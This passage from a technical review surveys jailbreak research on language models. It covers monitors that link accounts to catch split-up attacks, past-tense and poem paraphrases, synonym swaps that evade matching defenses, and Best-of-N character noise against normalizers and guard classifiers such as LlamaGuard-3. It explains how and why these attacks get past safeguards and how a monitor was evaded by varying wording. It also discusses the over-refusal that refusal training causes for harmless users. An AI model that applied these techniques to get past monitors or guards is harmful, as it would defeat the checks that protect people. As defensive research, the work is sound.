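| The whole conversation, for the overall purpose of the requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another prompt selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Memory raised detection from 78% to about 95%. But the monitor that judged the requests' overall purpose nearly always flagged too early, often just before the agent did anything harmful. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of the five monitors examined by 14 to 27 points. Many early flags landed on preparatory steps. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one where the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

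The timing scores are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the scores fell by about 12 points on average. One model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and language models labelled where the harm began.

Even the monitor that read a single message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while the guards in DecompBench flagged only about 3% of single steps. The tasks and the number of false alarms allowed differ, but the monitor also read what the agent did, which can reveal harm that the user's instructions leave out.

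Refusals caused many of the false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, although no harm had happened. An operator that blocked these conversations would be acting against users whose requests the agent had already refused. The operator might still want to know about the conversations, because a refused user may try again.

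### Monitors that link accounts

Reading the whole conversation does not help if each step comes from a different account. Brown and colleagues built such an attack to test defenses. A weaker model divided a hacking exercise into tasks that looked like ordinary engineering and gave each one to a separate GPT-5.2 agent. The weaker model solved none of the hard exercises alone and 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help.

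Their monitor looks for related requests across all users and works in four stages:

1. A small model scores each request for suspicion, based on the conversation so far.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers *e* that is similar for similar texts.
3. The program compares *e* with the center *c* of every existing cluster of conversations and picks the one with the largest product *e* · *c*. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
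4. When a cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

Only a small share of requests reaches the last stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Comparing a request with cluster centers also takes much less compute than comparing it with every past conversation.

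The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

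When catching 85% of the attacks in the larger stream, the linked monitor refused 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary monitor refused 9.0%. The linked monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, so some steps of a caught attack may already have succeeded. This generous rule may partly explain why the table shows catch rates of 55% and 75%, while the paper reports elsewhere that an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of the distributed attacks at modest false-alarm rates.

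Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that they could delay a review by varying the vocabulary of related requests, which scattered the requests among several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor compare each request with a group of nearby clusters. The monitor caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

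Harmless users also make requests in steps. A baker who asks about sponge, caramel and upturned cakes in three separate chats leaves the same record as the user who is secretly making a pineapple upside-down cake. Linking the chats does not help distinguish the two, because they differ only in what they do afterwards. Real attacks usually leave more clues, but harmless and malicious requests still overlap heavily in fields such as cybersecurity, where a company's own testers perform many of the same steps as an intruder.

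The false-alarm rates above probably understate the problem for such users, because the harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a service that handled a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 of them.

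## Paraphrase: past tense and verse

Splitting a request produces several related messages that a monitor can link. A paraphrase puts the whole request into one message in different words. The message uses ordinary characters and contains no code or puzzle, and an innocent person could have written it. A normalizer can't reverse the paraphrase, because no fixed character rule connects one correct English sentence to another with a similar meaning.

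Researchers have closely studied two ways to paraphrase a request, which are putting it in the past tense and rewriting it as a poem. The table shows harmless examples of both, checked by one filter that bans the word "pineapple" and another that bans only the exact question in the first row.

| The user sends | Filter for the word | Filter for the question |
|---|---|---|
| How do I peel a pineapple? | blocks | blocks |
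| How did cooks peel pineapples in the 1950s? | blocks | passes |
| A crowned fruit sits in armor on my shelf. / Tell me how I can strip it by myself. | passes | passes |

The past-tense question survives normalization if *r*, the plain request, is the whole question, but not if *r* is only the word "pineapple". An operator can therefore catch the question by banning that word, but the ban also blocks every question about the history of pineapples. The couplet gets past both the whole-question filter and the word filter because it never names the fruit.

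### Harmful requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They sent the target model up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The table gives the success rates as judged by GPT-4, their main judge.

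| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

R2D2's developers had trained it to resist prompts with automatically generated suffixes, but that training didn't protect it against requests in the past tense. The past tense also worked better on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with that known attack. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

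The 88% success rate depends on the number of attempts. On the first attempt, the past tense succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests. The success rate often leveled off after about ten attempts, whereas 20 attempts would break practically all requests if each had an independent 57% chance per attempt. GPT-4o must therefore have refused some requests in almost any wording GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them.

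Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 5% of harmless answers as harmful would, over 20 independent attempts, report a success on 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. GPT-4's error rate as a judge is unknown. Success rates on GPT-4o were lower with the other two judges, but they still rose from 1% to 65% with Llama 3 70B and from 13% to 73% with a set of rules.

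Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the weaker results in the future tense but test neither. The models' safety training may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as more benign. The paper's appendix also has instructions for past-tense rewriting where the future-tense ones should be, but this is probably a copying error, since the two sets of results differ so much.

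The researchers also suggest a broader explanation. Models may represent an idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses, so refusals learned in English carry over to other languages but not to the past tense. This remains a conjecture, and it fits poorly with the finding that GPT-4 had often failed to refuse requests in low-resource languages.

Some Crescendo conversations also use the past tense, and may end by asking how people made something in an earlier period. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this final question is often enough on its own. The replay experiments on other multi-turn attacks support this, since the last message alone sometimes worked as well as the whole conversation.

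They then tested OpenAI's first reasoning models. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, according to the GPT-4 judge. The summaries of the models' reasoning show that they often recognized a request might be harmful, then answered it as a historical question. But the answers were less specific than those of other models, and the researchers doubt that all of them were real jailbreaks. OpenAI's filter on incoming prompts blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

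### The cost of teaching a model to refuse

To see whether training could teach a model to refuse past-tense rewordings, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 of them, made from 50 harmful requests. They paired each rewording with the same short refusal, mixed in ordinary conversations, and tested the model on 50 other harmful requests. They also counted how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

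| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success, up to 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack is easy to stop if wrongful refusals don't matter. With 5% refusals in the training mix, the model gave no harmful answers, but it turned away more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The mildest mix, with 2% refusals, seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it removed two thirds of the attack's successes and added only three wrongful refusals per hundred harmless requests. It also needed the most data. Every mix contained 394 refusals, so a 2% share implies about 19,300 ordinary conversations, compared with about 900 for a 30% share.

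The experiment probably underestimates wrongful refusals for users who ask about history. The 100 harmless requests were the standard ones from JailbreakBench, and the paper describes no test on harmless questions about the past. A model trained on hundreds of refusals of past-tense questions might learn to refuse history questions in particular.

The wording of the training examples may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on one stock refusal sentence with training on 15 differently worded ones, each followed by the same explanation. The varied wording made models more willing to answer harmless requests that only look harmful. Models did better still when the examples contained the explanation and no refusal sentence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a single stock sentence without an explanation, so a developer who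 repeated their experiment with these changes might get a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Requests written as poems

Rewriting a request as a poem changes more than its tense. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 poems in English and Italian that express harmful requests through metaphor and end with an explicit instruction. The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine providers, and on average 62% of the answers were harmful. They withheld the poems for safety and published a harmless substitute about a baker's secret oven, which ends by asking how to make a layered cake.

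The 62% has no baseline because the paper reports no results for the same 20 requests in prose. The paper also refers to the poems as the "top 20" in one table, so the researchers may have chosen them from a larger set.

A larger experiment does have a baseline. The researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each as a poem, with five of their own poems as style examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 8.08% for the original prompts to 43.07% for the poems.

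| Provider | Handwritten poems | Original prompts | Converted poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 10% | 72% |
| Google | 88% | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral | 87% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 80% | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot | 75% | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 70% | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 40% | 12% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 2% | 9% |

The first column averages each provider's models, which can differ widely. OpenAI's open-weight models answered 50% and 65% of the handwritten poems harmfully, while GPT-5 and its two smaller versions answered between 0% and 10% harmfully. The paper's text gives 45–55% for the Claude models, but its table gives 10%, 35% and 45%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less likely to respond harmfully to the converted poems than to the original prompts.

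"Universal" is therefore too strong for the effect. The abstract's claim that poems succeed up to 18 times as often as prose also describes an extreme case. The overall ratio is about five, and the figure of 18 seems to come from Qwen3 Max, where the success rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. Even so, the increase is very large at most providers, and the models were current when the researchers tested them.

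Smaller models often gave fewer harmful answers than larger ones from the same provider. On the converted poems, GPT-5 nano gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, GPT-5 mini 3.7% and GPT-5 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the metaphors, or may refuse prompts that look strange. The first explanation matches the results for word puzzles, where models that couldn't reconstruct a request couldn't answer it.

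Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 targets, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. People checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, and the paper reports strong agreement with the judges but gives no figure. Its introduction says people checked 5% of the answers, but 600 is 1%. The judging rules also counted an answer as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it contained no instructions. The researchers acknowledge that model judges tend to exaggerate harm, yet they say their own success rates are probably a lower bound.

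### What the follow-ups found

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is an essay without experiments, although its title suggests a replication in Portuguese. Queiroz criticizes the original study for using models both to write the poems and to judge the answers, and points out that nobody can check the poems because they remain secret. The original study also doesn't vary meter, rhyme and vocabulary separately, so readers can't tell which of them matters. Queiroz proposes tests with Portuguese verse forms, and suspects that experimental prose might work even better than verse because models recognize it less easily.

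In 2026, the same lab ran follow-up experiments that hid harmful instructions in science-fiction stories. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2026) reports an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models, though a table caption suggests that this figure covers only the ten most successful of 40 stories.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models. Direct prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% for the weakest style to 65% for the strongest. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.7%. None of the styles was plain verse, and each prompt also included an interpretive task, such as settling a theological debate. The benchmark therefore tests paraphrase together with the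 kind of diversion used in WordGame+.

DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that it wasn't entirely clear why the poems worked. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in a single open model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of AILuminate prompts in prose and 46.9% in verse. The researchers then added and removed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of prompts. When they removed the rhyme from 30 successful poems, the model refused 5 of them. When they added rhyme to 30 refused prose prompts, 7 succeeded.

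In those seven cases, the rhyme wasn't the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that models associate with harm. Putting the harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes, while swapping more neutral words did not. The poems seem to work partly by removing the word that gives the request away, as "the spiky tropical fruit" does. The researchers conclude that an unusual style and the missing vocabulary act together.

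Attention patterns record how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. Simple classifiers trained on the model's attention patterns could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but within either form they could tell harmful answers from safe ones only about 66% of the time. The model evidently detects verse, but this does little to help it refuse.

Two details weaken the comparison between verse and prose. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, so length may account for part of the effect, as it may for the prompts that framed legible requests as art. In a separate set of 20 hand-labelled pairs, Qwen gave harmful answers to seven poems and six prose prompts. That set is too small to overturn a result from 2,397 prompts, but it doesn't support it either.

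When the poetry study appeared, the news service MLex reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Meta had not immediately responded to its questions. According to a brief Particle News digest, *poetic prompts jailbreak ai models in 62 of tests researchers report*, only Anthropic had acknowledged the researchers' messages before publication, and Google DeepMind said it was updating its filters to look past artistic form.

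### When a paraphrase is still the same request

These studies all assume that the reworded prompt asks for the same thing as the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formal definition of a jailbreak doesn't require this. For a harmful request *R*, the attacker looks for a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *R*) = YES

where LLM(*P*) is the model's answer. The judge compares the answer with the original request, so *P* can mean something quite different as long as the answer serves *R*. For a filter, the useful test of sameness is therefore whether a full answer to the new wording would give the user what a full answer to the old one would have given.

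| Rewording of "How do I peel a pineapple?" | What a full answer provides | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| How did cooks peel pineapples in the 1950s? | Steps that still work today | In effect, yes |
| When did pineapples first reach Europe? | A date | No |
| Write a story in which a cook peels a pineapple. | Anything from one sentence to every step | It depends on the detail |
| How do I get the outside off before they arrive? | Nothing useful until the user explains | Not yet |

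The past tense often preserves a request for knowledge, because a method from the 1950s usually still works. It is less likely to preserve a request for a finished piece of writing. "Write an advertisement for pineapples" becomes "How did people advertise pineapples?", and the answer to that question is not an advertisement. This may partly explain why the past tense succeeded less often on harassment and disinformation than on hacking or fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attribute the difference to more obvious trigger words in harassment and disinformation requests. They do report that the attack struggled with very specific requests, and that o1 sometimes explained how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

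The converted poems raise the same question. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm as its original, and discarded fewer than 1%. But two prompts in the same category can ask for different things. DeepSeek-R1 also had to end each poem with a clear instruction, as the handwritten ones did. If some original prompts were vaguer, the conversion also made them more direct, and part of the rise in harmful answers would come from that directness.

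A rewording can also become too vague for the model to answer. In an example from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a model refused on safety grounds to answer a question about erasing evidence of a crime, but asked for clarification when the question mentioned only "the stuff at the place". To get a useful answer, the user would have to supply the missing detail in a later message, where a filter could look for it.

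Many people have good reasons to ask about the past. A history student may need to know how armies used poison gas, and a novelist may want a convincing forger. Their questions can be identical to an attacker's, so a filter that examines only the wording can't separate them. A filter can instead estimate what the answer would enable. A list of quantities and temperatures would help someone build a weapon far more than an account of why that weapon changed a war, whether the user asked in the present tense, the past tense or a sonnet.

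The prompt often doesn't determine whether the model will write history or instructions. "How did cooks peel pineapples?" could lead to a paragraph about the spread of kitchen gadgets or to numbered steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect rejecting harmful answers to be easier than anticipating every wording of a prompt. Judging the answer also lets a model cover the history and leave out the instructions, which helps a student more than a refusal does.

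### Paraphrases tuned to evade a matching defense

Rewording also has drawbacks for attackers. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and blocks close matches. A model then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and another check examines the target model's answers.

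To attack the matching step, the researchers started with 1,440 existing jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small and weakly protected model. GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt was no longer similar enough to the known ones to trigger a match.

| Prompts that | Originals | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the matching step | not reported | 16.1% |
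| Got past all checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Produced a successful jailbreak | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The paraphrases succeeded less than a third as often as the originals, partly because fewer of them got past the input checks to the target model. Of the prompts that did, about 71% of the originals succeeded, compared with 42% of the paraphrases (20 of 48). Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonym swaps weakened the features that made the prompts effective. The paraphrase defense against ArtPrompt may have worked for a similar reason.

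This is good evidence that evading a matcher and jailbreaking a model are different goals, and that pursuing one can hurt the other. It is weaker evidence about the other paraphrases in this section, because Chang and colleagues reworded finished jailbreak prompts, which often depend on an exact form, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded plain questions, which don't. Chang and colleagues' total of 1,440 prompts is consistent with nine attack families of 160 requests each, which would include Base64 strings and automatically generated suffixes that synonyms can only damage.

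The attack was also simple. It swapped in synonyms only until a prompt fell below the matching step's threshold, without checking whether the prompt still worked. An attacker who kept only the rewordings that drew a harmful answer, as the past-tense study did with its 20 attempts, would probably do better than 1.4%. Chang and colleagues didn't run that test, and they tried the paraphrases on only one target model.

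## A test of normalization against random character noise

In a test from July 2026, a normalizer did almost nothing to stop random character noise, such as scrambled letters and stray capitals, even though this noise looks easier to undo than a paraphrase because it alters only characters. The same kind of cleaning works nearly perfectly on invisible characters and well on look-alike letters, which its rules cover.

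### Where cleaning works

Normalization has had its clearest successes in tests on detectors that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. These tests don't involve jailbreaks or harmful requests, but people use some of the same character tricks to evade the detectors, so the tests measure how well normalization undoes those tricks.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered English documents in eleven ways and scored them with nine detectors. They then cleaned the documents by deleting zero-width characters, replacing look-alike letters using a list of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. The table gives the similarity between each altered document and its original, based on the three-character sequences they contain, where 1 means identical.

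| Alteration | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Documents identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Misspellings | 0.991 | 0.991 | 22% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |

Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The other 3% differ only because their originals contained characters that NFKC changes. For misspellings, 22% of the documents matched their originals after cleaning, but only because the attack had found nothing to change in them.

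The low figure for look-alike letters is mainly due to one letter missing from the table. The attack replaced the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the table contained only the Greek one. A document with the Cyrillic letter was readable after normalization but not identical to the original. This had little effect on the detectors, which caught between 86% and 104% as much machine-written text as they did before the attack.

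Cleaning also reduced false positives on human writing. One detector, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human documents, flagged 98% of them when they contained zero-width characters. After cleaning, it flagged 1% again.

A larger table of look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's full list, did worse. It caught more of the substituted letters, but it also rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more human text. This is direct evidence for trimming the table before using it to rewrite text.

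In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, another study of detectors, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on normalized text and tested it on altered documents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 1.12% of machine-written documents with zero-width characters and 11.05% of those with look-alike letters. When they normalized the test documents too, it caught 96.98% of both, the same rate as on unaltered text. They conclude that normalization eliminates these two attacks. Normalization gave no comparable gain on the other ten kinds of alteration.

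Normalizing the training data backfired because it made many altered documents identical to their originals, and the researchers' program then removed the duplicates, so the model never learned from altered text. A model trained on the raw documents caught 74% of the zero-width cases and 86% of the look-alike cases even when they weren't normalized. Training on raw text and normalizing only the documents being checked worked best. Guard classifiers might show the same pattern, but neither study tested one.

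The restoration results should carry over to prompts, because recovering a string doesn't depend on which program reads it next. The recovery in detection may not carry over, because a guard classifier judges harm rather than authorship, and an attacker can keep trying until one prompt gets through.

### Twelve character tricks against guards

Hackett and colleagues tested guards directly, using 476 prompt injections (prompts that try to make a model follow instructions its operator didn't intend) and 78 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the average share of these prompts that the guards missed under eleven of the study's twelve tricks. The last column comes from the rules of the five-step normalizer, not from an experiment.

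| Trick | Injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | After the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message hidden in an emoji | 100% | 100% | Hidden message deleted |
| Message hidden in tag characters | 90% | 82% | Hidden message deleted |
| Digits in place of letters | 81% | 95% | Digits remain |
| Text written backwards | 79% | 99% | Still backwards |
| Upside-down text | 64% | 100% | Still backwards |
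| Look-alike, zero-width or full-width letters | 44–76% | 44–76% | Plain text restored |
| Accents or underlines | 44–76% | 44–76% | Marks remain |
| Letters deleted at random | 27% | 8% | Letters still missing |

The twelfth trick, putting a space between letters, also survives. The five steps therefore restore the plain text for three of the twelve tricks. They delete the two hidden messages if the normalizer's list of invisible characters includes the ones that carry them.

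The remaining seven tricks still disguise the text after normalization. An operator could add a rule that removes accents and underlines, as Mady and colleagues do in their English-only system, but that rule would damage French and Vietnamese text.

Deleting letters at random fooled the guards least often, so a single misspelled copy of a request is a weak attack. But an attacker who sends a hundred different misspelled copies has a hundred chances to get past them.

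### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking, by Hughes, Price and colleagues, automates these repeated attempts. A program scrambles the letters within words, changes capitals at random and adds ASCII noise. It sends the result to the model and repeats with new random changes until one of *N* attempts gets a harmful answer. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran this attack on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 100 attempts per request, and had GPT-5 mini judge the answers. A request counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. To estimate what a smaller number of attempts would achieve, suppose that *k* of the *M* = 100 recorded attempts at a request succeeded. The chance that *N* attempts drawn at random from them include a success is

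1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a request with two successes, the chance is 2% with one attempt, 19% with ten, and 100% with all hundred. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in these tests, an average attempt with character noise succeeded 11% of the time, yet the attack broke 89 of the 100 requests.

The researchers ran a second attack, based on code completion. It places the request inside an unfinished program and asks the model to complete the program, so that the answer appears as part of the code. The prompt for a given request is the same in all 100 attempts, which differ only because the model samples its answers at random.

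In an early version of the experiment, the researchers had set the model to choose its most likely words every time, so the hundred attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. They corrected the setting and reran all the tests. They recommend counting the distinct answers per request, because each answer looks normal on its own even when the setting is wrong.

### Why the normalizer merged nothing

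Zhang and colleagues built a normalizer that applies NFKC, case folding and whitespace collapse, and also deletes control and zero-width characters. If it worked against Best-of-N, it would turn many noisy variants into the same string, leaving the attacker with fewer distinct attempts. They measured this with the collapse rate:

collapse rate = 1 − (distinct variants after cleaning / distinct variants before cleaning)

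Here are four harmless variants of one question.

| The user sends | After normalization |
|---|---|
| How do I peel a PINEapple? | how do i peel a pineapple? |
| hOw dO i pEEl a pineAPPLE? | how do i peel a pineapple? |
| How do I peEl a pINeaplpe? | how do i peel a pineaplpe? |
| HOw do i PEel a pIenApple? | how do i peel a pienapple? |

Four strings become three, so the collapse rate is 1 − 3/4 = 25%. A filter for "pineapple" would block the top two and miss the others.

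The collapse rate was 0%, as every request had 100 distinct variants both before and after cleaning. Case folding removed the random capitals, but the variants also differed in their scrambled letters and noise, so none of them merged. Scrambled letters are ordinary ASCII, which NFKC doesn't change, and the normalizer had no step that repairs spelling. It also lacked a confusable mapping, but the trimmed table wouldn't have changed those letters either.

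Chance alone seldom produces the same scramble twice. If there are *K* equally likely scrambles, the probability that *n* variants are all different is about

exp(−*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*K*)

The letters of "pineapple" have 30,240 possible orders, so 100 random scrambles of that word would all differ about 85% of the time. Also scrambling "peel", which has 12 possible orders, raises this to about 99%. Real requests contain more words, and the attack also adds other noise.

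By the same formula, Mady and colleagues' pipeline had a collapse rate of 35.4%, reducing a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223. Their rules undo the zero-width characters, look-alike letters and extra spaces in that sample. The collapse rate therefore depends on both the normalizer and the attack, and an operator has to measure it for each pairing.

Another lookup table would not be enough to repair the spelling. Sorting the letters of each word, as a filter might do for anagrams, would not be enough either, because the noise changes some characters as well as their order. A spelling corrector has to guess which word the user meant and can guess wrong.

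A language model that paraphrases the prompt would probably also correct its spelling. Zhang and colleagues tested such a defense, SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases each prompt five times and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. It reduced the number of requests on which character noise succeeded from 89 to 67 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 92 to 84 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 62 to 41 for Gemma 2 9B. SemanticSmooth may do worse in practice, because the model that judged the answers in these runs also received the original, undisguised request, which a real defender wouldn't have.

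### What cleaning did to the success rate

The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, broken on Llama 3.1 8B. In the columns with cleaning, both the guard and the model received the cleaned prompt. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard are guard classifiers.

| Attack | No defense | Cleaning only | LlamaGuard-3 only | Cleaning, then LlamaGuard-3 | Cleaning, then WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
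| Character noise | 89 | 89 | 16 | 23 | 78 |
| Code completion | 95 | 97 | 13 | 6 | 58 |

Cleaning alone changed almost nothing. Even the code prompts still worked, although whitespace collapse removes a program's line breaks and indentation.

On single attempts, cleaning may have helped the attacker. The success rate of character noise rose from 11.3% to 15.0% per attempt, and the median number of attempts before the first success fell from 12.6 to 10.1. Zhang and colleagues explain that random capitals and noise also make a request harder for the model to read, so removing some of them gives it a clearer instruction. The estimated ranges for the two success rates overlap, and the difference disappears after 100 attempts. Still, the possible benefit to the attacker is another reason to clean only the filter's copy of the request.

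Cleaning also failed to improve LlamaGuard-3 against character noise. There were 16 broken requests without cleaning and 23 with it. The gap could be chance, and the two setups also differ in which copy the model received, so it doesn't show that cleaning weakened the guard. But the result gives an operator no reason to expect a normalizer to solve the problem.

### Varied wording against a fixed code

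Character noise keeps the request in plain words and sends 100 different prompts, while the code prompt puts the request into a program and sends the same prompt 100 times. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhang and colleagues also tested plain requests sent 100 times, 100 paraphrases of each request written by a language model, and the same paraphrases inside the code prompt. They ran these tests against LlamaGuard-3 without a normalizer.

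| Form of the request | The 100 prompts | No defense | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | identical | 52 | 5 |
| Character noise | all different | 89 | 16 |
| Paraphrase | nearly all different | 69 | 52 |
| Code | identical | 95 | 13 |
| Code around a paraphrase | nearly all different | 99 | 57 |

Without a defense, repeating the plain request broke 52 of the 100, so random sampling accounts for much of the attack's success on this model. LlamaGuard-3 cut the 52 to 5.

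Varying the text inside the code prompt raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54). Wrapping a paraphrase in code broke only five more requests than the paraphrase alone (interval −8 to 17). LlamaGuard-3 is therefore vulnerable to varied wording, and wrapping that wording in code gives no detectable advantage.

LlamaGuard-3 nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, which explains most of this pattern. When the code prompt stayed the same, 86 requests never got past the guard, 10 got past on every attempt and 4 got past on some attempts. With character noise, 2.6% of the prompts got past, but 53 requests had at least one variant that did. If every variant had the same independent 2.6% chance, about 93 requests would have had at least one get past, so LlamaGuard-3 must recognize some requests much more reliably than others.

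Only 16 of the 53 scrambled requests that got past the guard produced a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 14 code requests that got through at least once. The model may refuse a scrambled request because the request is still recognizably harmful.

An attack's success doesn't depend only on the number of different prompts. Character noise and paraphrase each gave about 100 variants per request, but paraphrases broke 52 requests and character noise broke 16. With cleaning and WildGuard, character noise broke 78 requests and paraphrases broke 26. WildGuard seems to handle changes in wording better than LlamaGuard-3 does, but changes in spelling worse. An operator can check this before choosing a guard by counting how many requests have at least one variant that passes the guard, which needs no judge or chatbot.

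### How much of the success is usable

The paper's main result concerns SAGE, a defense that asks the model to check each request for harm before answering. On Llama 3.1 8B, character noise got only 3 requests past SAGE, while the fixed code prompt got 67 past it. Paraphrasing inside the code prompt raised this to 74, a difference that could easily be chance.

Many of those successes were of little use to an attacker. GPT-5 mini graded every successful answer under SAGE and marked an answer as actionable only if it gave specific, usable details.

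| Model | Requests broken under SAGE | Requests with an actionable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 1 |

There are about three times as many broken requests as actionable ones on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, and the gap is larger on the other two. On Llama 3.1 8B, 53% of the successful answers contained only structure without substance, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the LlamaGuard-3 results this way, so nobody knows how many of the 57 requests broken by varied code gave the attacker anything usable.

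Most of the code results also come from a version of the prompt with a bug. When the researchers fixed the bug and reran the SAGE test on Llama 3.1 8B, they counted 61 broken requests in one run and 59 in another, instead of 67.

GPT-5 mini was the only judge used for these counts. Its agreement with one researcher's hand labels on 100 answers, corrected for chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. But those 100 answers came from other models and included no Best-of-N attempts. When WildGuard instead judged the answers behind these counts, the count for character noise against LlamaGuard-3 rose from 16 to 25. WildGuard's results still supported the finding that cleaning alone barely helps, with counts for character noise of 100 without cleaning and 96 with it.

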